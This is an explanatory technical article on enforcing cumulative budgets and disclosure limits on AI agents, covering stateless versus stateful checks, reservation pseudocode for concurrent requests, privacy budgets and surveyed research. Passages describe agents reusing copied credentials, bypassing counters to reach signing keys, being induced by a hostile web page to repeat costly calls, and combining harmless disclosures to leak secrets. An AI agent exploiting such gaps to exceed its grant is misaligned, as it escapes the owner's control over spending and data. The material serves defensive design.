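# Cumulative limits and time-based quotas on what an AI agent may do

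## Why limits on single actions do not limit the total

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task described in ordinary language through a series of actions, such as database queries, emails or payments, which a language model selects along the way. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) define agents similarly in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* and note that the model determines the number and order of actions only at runtime. The runs they have seen range from a handful of steps to thousands.

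An organisation that lets an AI agent spend its money or release its records will usually want to limit the agent. A per-action ceiling is the most that one action may spend or affect. A cumulative limit is the most that all actions under one grant of authority may spend or affect, over the life of the grant or within a stated period such as a week. An agent can stay under the ceiling in every action and still exceed the cumulative limit, so a control that checks each request separately cannot enforce the cumulative limit.

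### Credentials and the systems that check them

The issuer is the party that grants an agent its authority, for instance a company's finance department acting through its identity system. It issues a credential, which is a signed statement of what the agent may do and under which conditions. The cryptographic signature makes any alteration detectable. The agent presents the credential with its request, for example to a supplier's ordering system, where a component called the enforcer allows or denies the request. The issuer and enforcer often belong to different organisations, and the enforcer may have no information about the agent beyond what the credential and the request contain.

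A stateless check depends only on the credential, the request, the time and fixed policy. A stateful check also depends on a record of earlier actions. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) compares a rule of each kind for the same transfer. The stateless rule denies any transfer above 10 credits, so the enforcer needs only the requested amount to apply it. The stateful rule denies a transfer if the team's spending over the past 24 hours, plus the requested amount, would exceed the team's budget. To apply this rule, the enforcer must also obtain the team's recent spending, which is not in the request and changes with every transfer.

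Ordinary access control is mostly stateless, meaning that its decisions ignore everything the agent has done before. Kaptein and colleagues treat it as a special case of a more general kind of policy. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but this observation hardly depends on experimental evidence.

A stateless check can be thorough. *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* (Madhira, 2026), a proposal for a portable authorization standard, describes a sequence of checks, none of which considers what the agent did earlier. The enforcer verifies the credential's signature, confirms that it trusts the issuer, and checks that the credential names the enforcer as an intended recipient. It requires the agent to prove possession of the matching private key, and it rejects a credential that has expired or been revoked by the issuer. It then looks for the requested action among the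 permissions and compares the fields of the request with the credential's conditions and its own local rules. If a field is missing or the enforcer cannot interpret a condition's type, it fails closed, meaning that it denies the action.

### The 26th order

Madhira also gives an example in which an agent may place individual orders of up to $2,000, but no more than $50,000 in total within a week. Suppose the enforcer checks only the per-order limit and the agent always orders the full $2,000. The first 25 orders total $50,000, exactly the weekly limit. The enforcer still allows a 26th order that week because it is within the per-order limit, which brings the total to $52,000.

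The real total for the week is now $52,000, which exceeds the cumulative limit by $2,000. This overshoot grows by another $2,000 with every further order. An auditor who examined the 26th order alone would find no fault in it, because its credential is genuine and in date and its amount is allowed.

Lowering the limit per order only delays when the agent exceeds the total limit. At $200 an order, it does so on the 251st order instead of the 26th, and it can no longer make a legitimate purchase of $2,000. The same problem applies to quantities other than money. One of Madhira's sample credentials lets a supply-chain agent disclose at most 100 records per interaction and is valid for all of 2026. With only that limit, a thousand interactions could release up to 100,000 records.

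### Why a repeated request passes again

The example generalizes. A stateless check makes its decision with a function D(c, r, t, p), where c is the credential, r the request, t the time and p the fixed policy. Suppose that D allows an order r for the amount a, and the agent sends the same order again a moment later. Only the time has changed, and the check uses it only to test whether it falls within the permitted period, which it still does. D therefore allows the second order and, by the same reasoning, every later one for as long as the credential stays valid.

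After n orders the agent has spent n × a. Nothing in D caps n, so the only guarantee is

total ≤ (per-action ceiling) × N,

where N is the number of requests that can get through while the credential is valid. That number depends on the speed of the agent, the network and the supplier, and the issuer controls none of them by signing a ceiling. Nor do the requests have to be identical. An agent may put a fresh order number on each one, and a stateless check accepts the new number as readily as the old, since it has no list of numbers already seen.

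Madhira wants any two correct enforcers to reach the same decision when given the same credential, request and rules. This consistency lets organisations accept the same credential without sharing a database, but it also guarantees that a request allowed once will be allowed again if the agent repeats it with the same credential and rules.

An expiry date stops the total from growing forever, but it doesn't limit how many actions an agent can take before then. At one order a second, a credential that lasts a week allows 604,800 orders, or about $1.2 billion at $2,000 each. A credential that lasts an hour allows 3,600 orders, or $7.2 million. To hold the total to $50,000 by expiry alone, the issuer would have to let the credential lapse after 25 seconds, and an agent that sent ten orders a second would still spend ten times the limit. Short-lived credentials may also need renewal, and if the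 issuer renews them on demand, the total can keep growing. If the issuer instead counts renewals and refuses the next one at the right moment, it is keeping a record and no longer relying on expiry alone.

Single-use credentials come closer to limiting the total. The issuer could sign 25 of them for the week, each good for one order of up to $2,000, and if the agent uses each at most once, the total cannot pass $50,000. But a credential is data, so the agent can present a copy of it. The copy has the same valid signature and expiry date, so a stateless check allows it too. To refuse the copy, whether it is an attempt to cheat or an innocent retry, the enforcer needs a list of used credentials. The list can be very small, here 25 yes-or-no entries, but it is a record of past actions.

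Other familiar controls also rely on a record. A rate limit of one order an hour restricts the count only if the enforcer has stored the time of the last order. The issuer could revoke the credential once spending reaches $50,000, and Madhira's enforcer would detect this because it checks for revocation at every request, but someone must have been adding up the orders to know when to revoke. A credential to pay one particular invoice is fairly safe without further controls if the accounts system blocks second payments, and the record in that case is the system's list of paid invoices.

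A policy rule can stay stateless if the surrounding application attaches the amount already spent to each request. The rule then only has to compare two numbers. The overall decision is still stateful, because the application has to track or look up that amount. Peng and Wu add that the policy engine receives the amount but does not control the updates that may make it wrong.

### Enforcement as an automaton with memory

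The theory of such controls is older than AI agents. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (February 2000), Schneider asked which policies a mechanism can enforce if it only monitors a running program's steps and stops the program before a forbidden one. He described these mechanisms as security automata, which have a set of states, one or more starting states, and a rule that gives the possible next states for each combination of current state and program step. Before each step, the monitor checks whether the rule gives a next state. If it does, the program proceeds and the automaton changes state accordingly. If not, the monitor halts the program.

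In Schneider's first example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. Two states are enough to express this rule, one for "no file read" and one for "file read". The first state has a transition for a send operation and the second has none, so whether a send is acceptable depends on whether the program has already read a file.

The weekly limit fits the same scheme. Let the state be the amount s spent so far this week, starting at zero. An order for a dollars takes the automaton from s to s + a if a is at most 2,000 and s + a is at most 50,000; otherwise the order has no transition. After 25 orders of $2,000, the automaton is in state 50,000, and the 26th order fails. A stateless check with the same $2,000 ceiling amounts to an automaton with a single state. Every allowed order returns the automaton to that state, so the same order will be allowed again.

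Storing the total takes very little memory. Counted in cents, it has 5,000,001 possible values, which fit in 23 bits. Schneider identified policies that need ever-growing storage, including one that requires the sum of all past values of a variable, but a capped total stops growing at the cap. He saw no reason to expect policies in real systems to need much storage.

Schneider's main result is that a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are policies whose violation occurs at a definite point in a finite history and cannot be repaired by any later step. A cumulative limit is a safety property because the breach occurs at the order that takes the total past $50,000. Basin et al. (2012), who refined his framework, likewise give history-based access control as an example of an enforceable policy.

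Even when a limit is a safety property, a monitor can enforce it only if it can prevent the step that would break the limit. A monitor that receives notice of orders only after the supplier has shipped them can keep an accurate total but cannot stop that total from exceeding the limit.

### A test with ten transfers

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) compares the two kinds of check on actual software. The protocol is a draft specification for a layer between agents and the systems they act on. It gives each request a risk score, which the agent's recent history can raise. It approves requests that score up to 39, denies those that score 70 or more, and escalates the rest for review. Fernandez compares it with Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely adopted policy engine that evaluates each request separately.

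In the test, one agent made ten consecutive requests to one resource for the same kind of financial transfer. Each request scored 35 on its own, low enough for approval. OPA allowed all ten, as did a version of the protocol with its memory switched off. The full protocol approved the first two, escalated the third and denied the remaining seven.

The scoring rules explain this pattern. Fernandez took the request profile from a companion experiment, in which two earlier requests of the same kind within five minutes add 15 points and more than two within a minute add another 20. The third request therefore scores 50 and the fourth 70. After three denials the protocol entered a cooldown, during which it refuses everything from the agent, and this caused the last four refusals. In a longer run of 500 requests, each valid by itself, a stateless engine with the same basic scoring approved all 500,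 while the full protocol let two proceed without review.

These results illustrate the argument above more than they add evidence for it. Fernandez built the comparison around his own system and describes it as a way to isolate a difference in capability, not as a statistical benchmark. The outcome followed from the set-up, since OPA had no record of earlier transfers. When Fernandez gave OPA a request count from outside, it denied transfers once the count reached the threshold, but the surrounding software had to keep the count accurate. The contrast is therefore between having a record and lacking one, and other products already have one. Peng and Wu report that two deployed tools for governing agents, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Omnigent, have their own cost controls, and that Omnigent's controls check cumulative spending per session or per user per day.

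The protocol's memory would not enforce the $50,000 limit either, at least through these rules, which count similar requests within a few minutes and do not add up amounts. An agent that placed one $2,000 order every six minutes would trigger neither rule, and in a week its 1,680 orders could total $3.36 million. The protocol also keeps separate counts for each agent. In the companion experiment, Fernandez found that the number of approved actions was exactly twice the number of agents, so five agents together obtained ten approvals. A check with memory limits only the quantity it records, and only for the party whose record it keeps, so a spending limit needs a record of all spending under the grant.

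Madhira outlines three kinds of mechanism for keeping such a record. In the first, a state authority, a service or ledger whose figure is treated as correct, keeps a running total of what the agent has used, and the enforcer checks that total before allowing an action. In the second, the issuer gives each enforcer a share of the limit, called a quota slice, for a fixed period called a quota epoch. The enforcer counts use against its slice locally until the period ends and the quota renews. In the third, the agent carries a state voucher, a signed record of the amount used or left, from one enforcer to the next. Each enforcer verifies the voucher and signs an updated one after a successful request.

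## What the limit counts and what escapes the count

A running total requires the issuer to choose a unit, decide whose actions to include, and specify when an action counts. Each choice leaves something out, so an agent can do more than the issuer intended while the recorded total stays within the limit.

### Choosing a unit

Money is a suitable unit for limiting purchases. To limit the cost of running the agent itself, an operator may instead count tokens, the fragments of text by which providers price language models, or calls. Calls are the easiest to count, and several popular agent frameworks let a developer cap them, but one call can cost many times as much as another. In *Token Budgets*, Sajjad Khan (2026) ran a task in which an agent keeps retrying after an error, with a spending limit of $0.0054. Frameworks that capped only the number of steps overshot this limit badly on models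 that write long answers, in the worst case by a reported 1,395%.

Even a limit on spending may need several totals. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that pay in cryptocurrency. It keeps a separate total for each asset and never converts between them. If the owner allows 100 units a day of each of two dollar-backed tokens, the agent can spend about $200 a day, and no total covers both. Counting all payments in a common unit would close this gap, but the enforcer would then need an exchange rate and a rule for whether to revalue past payments when the rate changes. If an asset has no limit, the protocol does send payments in that asset to the owner for review.

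A limit on disclosures must also specify whether repeats count, because an agent can reveal the same address three times. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) counts each protected value only once. In its 970 test runs, most first-time disclosures came early, so a total of this kind levels off as a run continues. The enforcer must keep a record of which values the agent has already revealed, which takes far more storage than a single sum.

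### Whose actions count, and when

In Wang's protocol, an agent may delegate work to sub-agents, and whatever they spend also reduces the parent's remaining budget. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes an authorization layer in which each sub-agent inherits the amount its parent has already used. However, the budget is set at the start of a session, so each session has its own.

A payment passes through several stages, so it matters when the budget is charged. Muruaga charges it before the action runs. Wang reserves the money when the payment passes the policy check and makes the debit permanent when the signing component releases the signature. The debit stands even if the payment never goes through, because the agent could still send the signed transaction later, and a refund would let it spend the same money twice. The check and the reservation also have to happen as one step, for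 reasons the next section explains.

### Costs that become known only afterwards

Unlike the price of a purchase order, the cost of a call to a language model isn't known in advance, because the provider charges for the text the model reads and generates, and the length of the answer is unpredictable. The enforcer can count an estimate against the limit, reserve the most the call could cost and refund the difference, or wait and count the actual cost after the call.

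Suppose the limit is $1.00 and each call costs $0.02 for the input plus $0.02 for every thousand tokens of output. The developer caps the output at 4,000 tokens, so a call costs at most $0.10. A typical call produces 1,000 tokens and costs $0.04.

If the enforcer charges a fixed estimate of $0.04 per call, it allows 25 calls under a $1.00 limit. If the answers average 2,000 tokens, each call actually costs $0.06 and the agent spends $1.50. If they average 500 tokens, the agent has spent only $0.75 when the enforcer stops it. The error grows with every call because nothing corrects it.

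Under the second rule, the enforcer reserves $0.10 before each call and refunds whatever the call did not use. After 22 typical calls the agent has spent $0.88, so another $0.10 reservation still fits under the $1.00 limit. After the 23rd it has spent $0.92, so the enforcer refuses the next call. The total cannot pass $1.00, but the last $0.08 goes unused. Without refunds, the agent would get only ten calls and spend $0.40.

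If the enforcer charges for each call after it finishes, it allows a call whenever the recorded total is below $1.00. After 24 typical calls, that total is $0.96. If the 25th call uses its full output allowance, the total rises to $1.06. The overshoot stays below $0.10 as long as calls run one at a time, but ten simultaneous calls could all be checked against the same $0.96 total and, if each used its full allowance, bring it to $1.96.

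Khan tested the second rule against existing tools on the retry task, this time with a limit of $0.02. Three of the tools capped steps, and two measured spending after each call. All five exceeded the limit in all 30 runs, while Khan's own software, which reserves budget before each call, never did. The 30 runs were nearly identical because the model's randomness was turned off, so they provide little more than one observation per tool. Another 160 runs of Khan's software with varying randomness also produced no violations, and these are better evidence.

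Reserving the worst-case cost can tie up a lot of money. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, and 2.5 times at the median. He estimates that an operator who runs 1,000 sessions a day at $0.50 each would have to commit about $3,000 a day to cover $500 of use. Asking the provider to count the input tokens first brings the reservation close to the actual cost but adds roughly one to two seconds to each call.

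The rule also works only if the assumed worst case is a true maximum. Reasoning models generate hidden text before they answer, and Khan reports that providers bill for five to fifty times as many hidden tokens as visible ones. The ordinary output cap does not cover this text, so the operator has to set the provider's separate limit on reasoning.

Refunds depend on the provider's report of what a call used. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions in which the provider reported only half of the real usage. Of these, 666 exceeded the limit, and the average overshoot across all sessions was 13.9%. When the provider reported only a fifth of the real usage, every session exceeded the limit, by 138% on average. Checking the provider's bill after every third call cut that average to 23%, as long as the billing data arrived in time.

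### Khan's catalogue of 63 overruns

Khan built the software in response to budget overruns reported by users and developers. He chose 21 agent projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that had at least 1,000 stars from users and either offered a budget setting or had a report of runaway spending. He then searched their public fault reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". In the first round, a language model filtered the results before Khan read them. In the second, he searched by hand. He kept 110 reports and counted 63 of them as confirmed overruns. In another 28, maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken. Of the rest, 14 were requests for such a control and 5 were borderline.

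A second person independently sorted the reports into fixed faults, unfixed faults, maintainers' statements and feature requests. The result closely matched the first sorting, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The figure of 63 comes from a different grouping, which Khan calls editorial, so this agreement does not directly support it.

The causes are less certain. Khan assigned all 110 reports, including those that describe no overrun, to eight groups:

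| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs that users could not see or track properly | 22 |
| Growing context, the text that the model reads again at each step | 13 |
| Growing stored data | 13 |
| No budget control, or one that does not work | 12 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

Agreement on these groups was only moderate, at 0.44, partly because one incident can have several causes. According to one passage in the paper, nobody re-coded the groups, which contradicts the agreement figure. The order of the causes is therefore approximate at best.

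The largest reported loss was about $2,150 for a single user, and it dominates the catalogue's monetary total. Another user spent $235 in four days with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Khan notes that he found no case where anyone stopped an overrun before a user had paid for it. That is expected in a collection of complaints, since people have no reason to file a report when a control works.

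For the same reason, the catalogue cannot show how often overruns happen. Khan selected projects partly because they had reported such problems, and he had no count of the runs that stayed within budget. The catalogue also omits closed-source products. Reports rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but the number of agents in use also grew. As a check, Khan examined 20 popular projects chosen without budget-related keywords and found qualifying reports in 12. This is weak evidence of what share of runs overspend, because a project needs only one report to be counted. The catalogue does establish that similar failures recur in separately developed software.

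Khan's remedy is a budget type for Rust, a programming language whose compiler can ensure that a program uses a value at most once. Spending from a budget consumes it and returns a smaller one, and splitting it for two sub-agents consumes the original. A program that copies a budget, or reuses one after handing it over, will not compile. The program still enforces the limit itself with ordinary arithmetic as it runs.

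In the main test of this remedy, three agents ran at once with a shared budget of 60 units, each unit worth a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units, so three calls would exceed the budget by 9. A careless Python version let all three agents check the budget before any had recorded its spending, and it overshot in all 30 trials, while a Python version with a proper lock never did. The Rust compiler rejected the careless version. A version that split the budget equally also never overshot, but it gave each agent 20 units, less than the estimated 31 per call, so no agent could work even though the full budget would have covered two calls. With a budget of 100 units, all three ran.

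A four-line Python counter with the same estimates did just as well for a single agent. The Rust type protects against a programmer's mistake in sharing a budget, but only within one program.

### Six ceilings, and which of them add up

Muruaga gives each session six ceilings. They cap compute cost, the number of irreversible effects, delegation depth, data sensitivity, cross-domain composition and total blast radius, which measures how much damage the misuse of a resource could do.

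Compute cost is easy to add up, because a dollar spent on one call equals a dollar spent on another. A system can also count irreversible effects. In one of Muruaga's tests, the system allowed at most two transfers and blocked the third. But a $5 transfer and a $5 million transfer each count as one, so a limit on the number of transfers works best alongside a limit on amounts.

Depth is the length of a delegation chain, so ten sub-agents started by the same agent add no more depth than one. Sensitivity works similarly, since reading two confidential files does not count as reading one in a higher class. For both, the enforcer compares the highest level reached with the ceiling. Muruaga does not define how to count cross-domain composition. If it means the number of separate domains an agent combines, the enforcer needs a list of those domains, and a second visit to the same domain does not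 raise the count.

Blast radius is harder to judge. Muruaga scores each resource from 0 to 1, with a default weight of 0.4 for how many people or systems it affects, 0.4 for irreversibility and 0.2 for sensitivity. A calendar entry scores 0.14 and a customer's personal record 0.72. The system adds these scores, so six calendar entries, at 0.84, use more of the budget than one customer record, though few people would agree that the calendar entries do more harm. The scoring method requires only that a resource worse in all three respects not score lower. This requirement puts resources in order but doesn't show that their scores can be added.

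Muruaga also proves that the reachable blast radius never grows as authority passes down a chain. The proof holds for any scores that stay the same throughout the chain, so it isn't evidence for these particular numbers. A total of such scores can still be a useful rough limit, as long as nobody treats it as a measurement of harm.

### Two harmless disclosures

Some harms don't show up in any total because they come from combining disclosures. Suppose one company agent tells an outsider a named employee's staff number, and another gives the reasons for this month's absences, listed by staff number only. Neither answer alone reveals anything about the employee's health, but together they show why that person was off sick. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes such attacks, in which an outsider combines answers that several agents each considered harmless. These two disclosures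 would use little of a 100-record limit, while 100 sets of shop opening hours would use all of it.

Counting each disclosure more heavily against the limit does not help. Suppose the limit is L and the two disclosures count as a and b. Blocking the pair requires a + b > L, so at least one of a and b must be greater than L/2. Any two disclosures of that kind then also exceed the limit, even if they are harmless together, as two entries from a staff directory usually are.

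*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) gives a legal definition of such cases. Each step is lawful on its own, the harm would not have occurred if any step had been missing, and together the steps carry information out of the setting where the person shared it, with a real effect on that person.

In the most extreme case, which comes from information theory, two leaks of zero bits add up to one bit. Let S be a secret bit and R the result of a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. One agent reveals R, and another reveals whether S and R are equal. Neither answer alone carries any information about S, but together they determine it. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a related result for agents that work one after another. Even if each agent's output reveals only a limited amount about that agent's own secrets, the whole sequence can reveal much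 more.

A rule against certain combinations of actions suits this problem better than a limit on their total. Muruaga's system keeps a list of forbidden pairs. For example, an agent cannot send an external message after reading confidential data. On InjecAgent, a public set of simulated attacks, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. With one pair missing from the list, 39.9% succeeded. Longer forbidden sequences catch an agent that first copies the data into another file. The system protects only against combinations on its list. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, describes composition as the outcome that controls on single steps address least.

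### Privacy budgets

For one kind of harm, mathematicians have proved a rule for adding up. Differential privacy protects people whose data an analyst queries, usually by adding random noise to the answers. Take two databases x and x′ that differ in one person's entry. In its simplest form, the definition requires that for every set of possible answers A, a randomized query M satisfies

P[M(x) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ A].

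The number ε limits how much one person's data can affect the result. At ε = 0.1, one person's entry can make any set of answers at most about 10.5% more likely.

When an analyst runs several queries, the probabilities of the successive answers multiply, so their ratios multiply too. The ratio for two queries is at most e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁+ε₂), so the values of ε add. This holds even if the analyst chooses each query after seeing the previous answer. With a budget of 1, an enforcer can allow ten queries at 0.1 and must refuse the 11th, just as a weekly limit of $50,000 rules out the 26th order.

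Simple addition is safe but often too strict. The advanced composition theorem gives a total that grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries, but the bound has a small probability δ of failing. For 10,000 queries at ε = 0.01, addition gives a total of 100, while the advanced bound gives about 6.3 if δ is one in a million.

Both theorems originally required the analyst to fix the number of queries and their ε values in advance. In *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) studied the case where these choices also depend on earlier answers. They defined a privacy filter, which halts the analysis before the loss exceeds a set budget, and a privacy odometer, which reports an upper bound on the loss so far. A valid filter or odometer can add up the ε values actually used.

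The advanced formula is not valid for those values. It relies on random losses partly cancelling out, and an analyst who can react to the answers may stop before they have. Rogers and colleagues constructed a filter whose bound is of the same order as the formula's but has larger constants, and proved that an odometer must sometimes give a slightly weaker bound. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) later gave a filter that matches the formula's bound, including the constants.

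The correct way to add privacy losses depends on how they are measured. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) describes Gaussian differential privacy, in which losses combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so losses of 0.3 and 0.4 give 0.5. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) shows that the obvious filter can fail for a more detailed measure that uses a whole curve instead of one number.

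These proofs don't carry over to most of what an agent discloses, because they cover only queries that are each differentially private. An exact answer about one person isn't differentially private for any finite ε, since changing that person's entry changes the answer with certainty. In the coin-toss example, if S and R are both stored data, each exact answer violates the definition on its own. A privacy budget can therefore have a proven meaning for an agent that reports noisy statistics, but not for one that sends a customer's address.

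### How a respected limit can still fail

A total can be correct for every action it counts and still miss actions that bypass the counter. Wang's guarantee holds only if every signature request goes through the policy engine. If the agent's software can reach the signing functions directly, it can spend without reducing the budget. Wang proposes putting the keys, the policy engine and the counters in one isolated process. That process reads the recipient and the amount from the transaction itself, ignores what the agent declares, and refers anything it cannot read to the owner.

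An agent can disclose information through more channels than it can spend money through. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* found disclosures in the inputs that agents passed to tools and in what they wrote to memory. These averaged only 0.089 per run, compared with 0.321 in the agents' ordinary behaviour, but an auditor who monitored only messages would have missed them. Each such channel needs its own count, or the agent should have no access to it.

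A limit also fails if one party can appear as several, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. *Big Bird* (2025) studies this attack in Attribution, a browser interface through which websites measure whether advertisements lead to purchases. Any web domain can use the interface, so an attacker with many domains gets a separate privacy budget for each. The defense is to keep one total for the party at risk, here the user's device, regardless of which domains send the queries. For agents, this means counting all their use against the owner's grant. Wang also requires the owner to sign a certificate for every new sub-agent, so an agent cannot create extra identities for itself.

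However, outsiders can use up the shared total. In the advertising case, the attacker's domains can exhaust the device's budget and block legitimate measurement, even though the user's privacy remains intact. *Big Bird* proposes quotas for the sites that show advertisements and those that record purchases, and a cap on how many domains can take part after a single user action. An attacker then needs many real user actions to exhaust the budget.

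An agent's budget is open to the same attack. A hostile web page may induce the agent to repeat expensive calls. A spending limit caps the loss but also stops legitimate work once the money is gone. Wang concedes that a burst of payments can use up the day's remaining budget within seconds of the start of permitted hours. Smaller quotas for each task or counterparty would contain the damage, but they would also block some legitimate work while money remains elsewhere in the budget.

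## Keeping one running total under concurrent requests

The simplest way to enforce a cumulative limit is to keep a running total and check it before every action. The enforcer reads the total, adds the requested amount, and compares the sum with the limit. If the sum is within the limit, the enforcer allows the action and then records the new total. This works as long as the enforcer finishes each request before starting the next. When several agents send requests at once, they can together exceed the limit even though the enforcer performs every step correctly.

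### Two transfers and ten credits

Peng and Wu give the example of a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. One agent asks to transfer 1 credit from Alice's account while another asks to transfer 1 credit from Bob's. The steps can interleave as follows:

| Step | Alice's transfer | Bob's transfer | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the total: 9 | | 9 |
| 2 | | Read the total: 9 | 9 |
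| 3 | 9 + 1 ≤ 10, so allow | | 9 |
| 4 | | 9 + 1 ≤ 10, so allow | 9 |
| 5 | Transfer and add 1 | | 10 |
| 6 | | Transfer and add 1 | 11 |

Programmers call this a check-then-act race. Both checks were correct for the total they used, but the total changed before the second transfer went through. Peng and Wu call the result stale authorization, in which a system acts on a permission after the facts behind it have changed. The recorded total can also be wrong. If each request writes back the sum it calculated earlier, both write 10, and the team appears to be within its limit after spending 11.

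The two transfers conflict over the team's total, but they debit different accounts, so a database that checks only for conflicting changes to an account won't detect the conflict.

When an agent sends k simultaneous requests, each for an amount a, the total can exceed the limit by k × a minus the room that was left. If an agent has room for one more $2,000 order under its weekly limit and sends ten at once, it can exceed the limit by $18,000. A faster check makes the race less likely but cannot rule it out. Slow actions make it more likely because the enforcer records the spending only when they finish.

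### Reserving before acting

To prevent the race, the state authority must compare the total with the limit and set the money aside in one indivisible step. In the pseudocode below, "atomically" means that no other request can read or change the grant's record partway through the block.

```
reserve(grant, request_id, amount):
    atomically:
        if grant is expired or revoked:         return DENY
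        if request_id was used before:          return DENY
        if amount <= 0:                         return DENY
        if spent + reserved + amount > limit:   return DENY
        reserved = reserved + amount
        store request_id, amount, a new secret token, "reserved"
    return token

settle(request_id, token, cost):      # after the action; cost <= amount
    atomically:
        if token is wrong or state is not "reserved": return ERROR
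        reserved = reserved - amount
        spent    = spent + cost
        state    = "settled"

release(request_id, token):           # only if the action did not happen
    atomically:
        if token is wrong or state is not "reserved": return ERROR
        reserved = reserved - amount
        state    = "released"
```

The reserve step simplifies a procedure from *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a single-author experimental draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. Schrock requires either a lock on the grant's record or a serializable transaction. The database guarantees that serializable transactions give the same result as if they had run one after another. An ordinary transaction may not be enough, because many databases default to weaker settings under which two transactions can both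 read 9 and both commit.

Without the test for a positive amount, a request for minus $10,000 would create $10,000 of extra room under the limit. The secret token stops one agent from cancelling another's reservation. In Schrock's design, the state authority also checks again for revocation just before the action, because a reservation sets money aside but does not guarantee that the agent may still spend it.

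The procedure maintains the invariant

spent + reserved ≤ limit.

The invariant holds at the start because both amounts are zero. A reservation raises the sum only after a check that the new sum is within the limit. Settling removes an amount from "reserved" and adds a cost no greater than that amount to "spent", so the sum cannot rise. A release lowers the sum. Because these steps take effect one at a time, the invariant holds after each of them. The reserved amount is never negative, so spending alone cannot exceed the limit. In the ten-credit case, the first reservation brings the sum to 10 and the state authority denies the second.

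Only the bookkeeping has to be indivisible. The action runs after the reservation, so other agents can reserve from the same budget during a slow model call. The locked Python version in Khan's three-agent test worked this way and never exceeded the budget.

*Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) proves the invariant for a Python library that wraps an agent's model and tool calls. Limits can be nested, for example one for an agent and another for its team, and a request must fit under all of them in the same transaction. The proof assumes that every action costs exactly its estimate. If some actions cost more, the total can exceed the limit by at most the sum of those overruns.

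It also assumes that each process keeps its reservation until its action ends. The library lets reservations expire so that a crashed process does not tie up money forever. In two tests, a suspended process resumed after another process had reused its expired reservation. Both actions went ahead, and the total exceeded the limit.

In the main test, Syed and Silaghi ran groups of processes against the PostgreSQL database and timed their requests to collide. None of the 122 groups that met the proof's assumptions exceeded the limit. They also tried three weaker counters: one that checked only after the fact, one with a lock that covered a single process, and one that ignored open reservations. Each exceeded the limit by 280 units in total, which shows that the test did provoke the race. But all processes ran on one computer, so the results do not cover network failures between machines.

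The failure of the single-process lock also explains why enforcers need a common record. For a single cumulative limit, Schrock requires all enforcers that accept the credential to use the same state authority. Copying the remaining balance to each enforcer, or exchanging spending logs afterwards, does not meet this requirement. If enforcers cannot share a record, Schrock allows the issuer to promise only a limit per enforcer. With five enforcers and a limit of $50,000 at each, an agent could spend $250,000 in total.

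### Global locks, transactions and declared state

A global lock is the easiest way to make the check and the action indivisible. The system handles one request from start to finish while all others wait. This keeps the totals correct, but a transfer by the sales team may have to wait for one by the research team, even though the teams have separate budgets.

A programmer can instead write a database transaction that reads the team's total, compares it with the limit and makes the transfer. Transfers then have to wait for each other only if they affect the same total. But the spending rule becomes part of the payment code. To change a daily limit to a weekly one, someone has to edit and review code that moves money, and an auditor cannot easily tell which version of the rule allowed a given transfer.

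Peng and Wu built a research prototype, MasuGate, to combine the concurrency of such transactions with separate policy files. The system that holds the accounts, which they call the provider, declares which shared state each lookup and action uses. For example, it declares that looking up the research team's spending depends on a label such as "team-budget:research", and that a transfer by that team changes the state under the same label. MasuGate collects and locks the labels for a request, then evaluates the policy, makes the transfer, updates the total and writes an audit record before it releases the locks. Alice's and Bob's transfers share a label, so one waits for the other, while a transfer by another team can go ahead.

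MasuGate can find the labels in advance because its policy language is small. A rule may compare fields of the request and call declared lookups, but it cannot run loops or other code. The method still depends on the provider to supply every necessary label, because a missing one lets the race return. An extra label only slows the system down. An administrator's script that changes the budget directly also bypasses the locks. Peng and Wu let policy authors use established database techniques without writing database code, and do not claim a new locking technique.

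### Policy-state serializability

The invariant applies to a numerical limit, but policies may also depend on approvals, stock levels or risk scores. Peng and Wu therefore define a more general standard, policy-state serializability. A concurrent run meets it if handling the same requests one at a time, in some order, would have produced the same decisions and results.

For the exact definition, let the policy state S be all the recorded facts that policies may consult, and let H be a history of requests that have each ended in an allow or a deny. H is policy-state serializable if some sequence of the same requests meets five conditions:

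1. If one request ended before another began, it also comes first in the sequence.
2. Each decision is the one that the policies give for the state immediately before that request's place in the sequence.
3. Each allowed request takes effect at its place.
4. Denied requests have no effect.
5. The sequence produces the same effects as H and leaves the same final policy state.

In symbols, let Sᵢ be the state before request rᵢ, and let Qᵢ return the facts that the policy Pᵢ looks up. The decision is then

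dᵢ = Pᵢ(rᵢ, Qᵢ(Sᵢ, rᵢ)).

If the decision dᵢ is to allow request rᵢ, the next state is Sᵢ₊₁ = Eᵢ(Sᵢ, rᵢ), where Eᵢ is the action's effect on the policy state. If the decision is to deny it, Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ.

The ten-credit race fails this test. If Alice's transfer comes first, the total becomes 10 and the policy denies Bob's, but the real system allowed both. The same contradiction arises if Bob's comes first, and those are the only two possible orders.

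The second condition also rules out wrongful denials. An enforcer that denied every request would never let spending exceed a limit, but it would violate policy-state serializability whenever it denied a request that would have fit within the limit.

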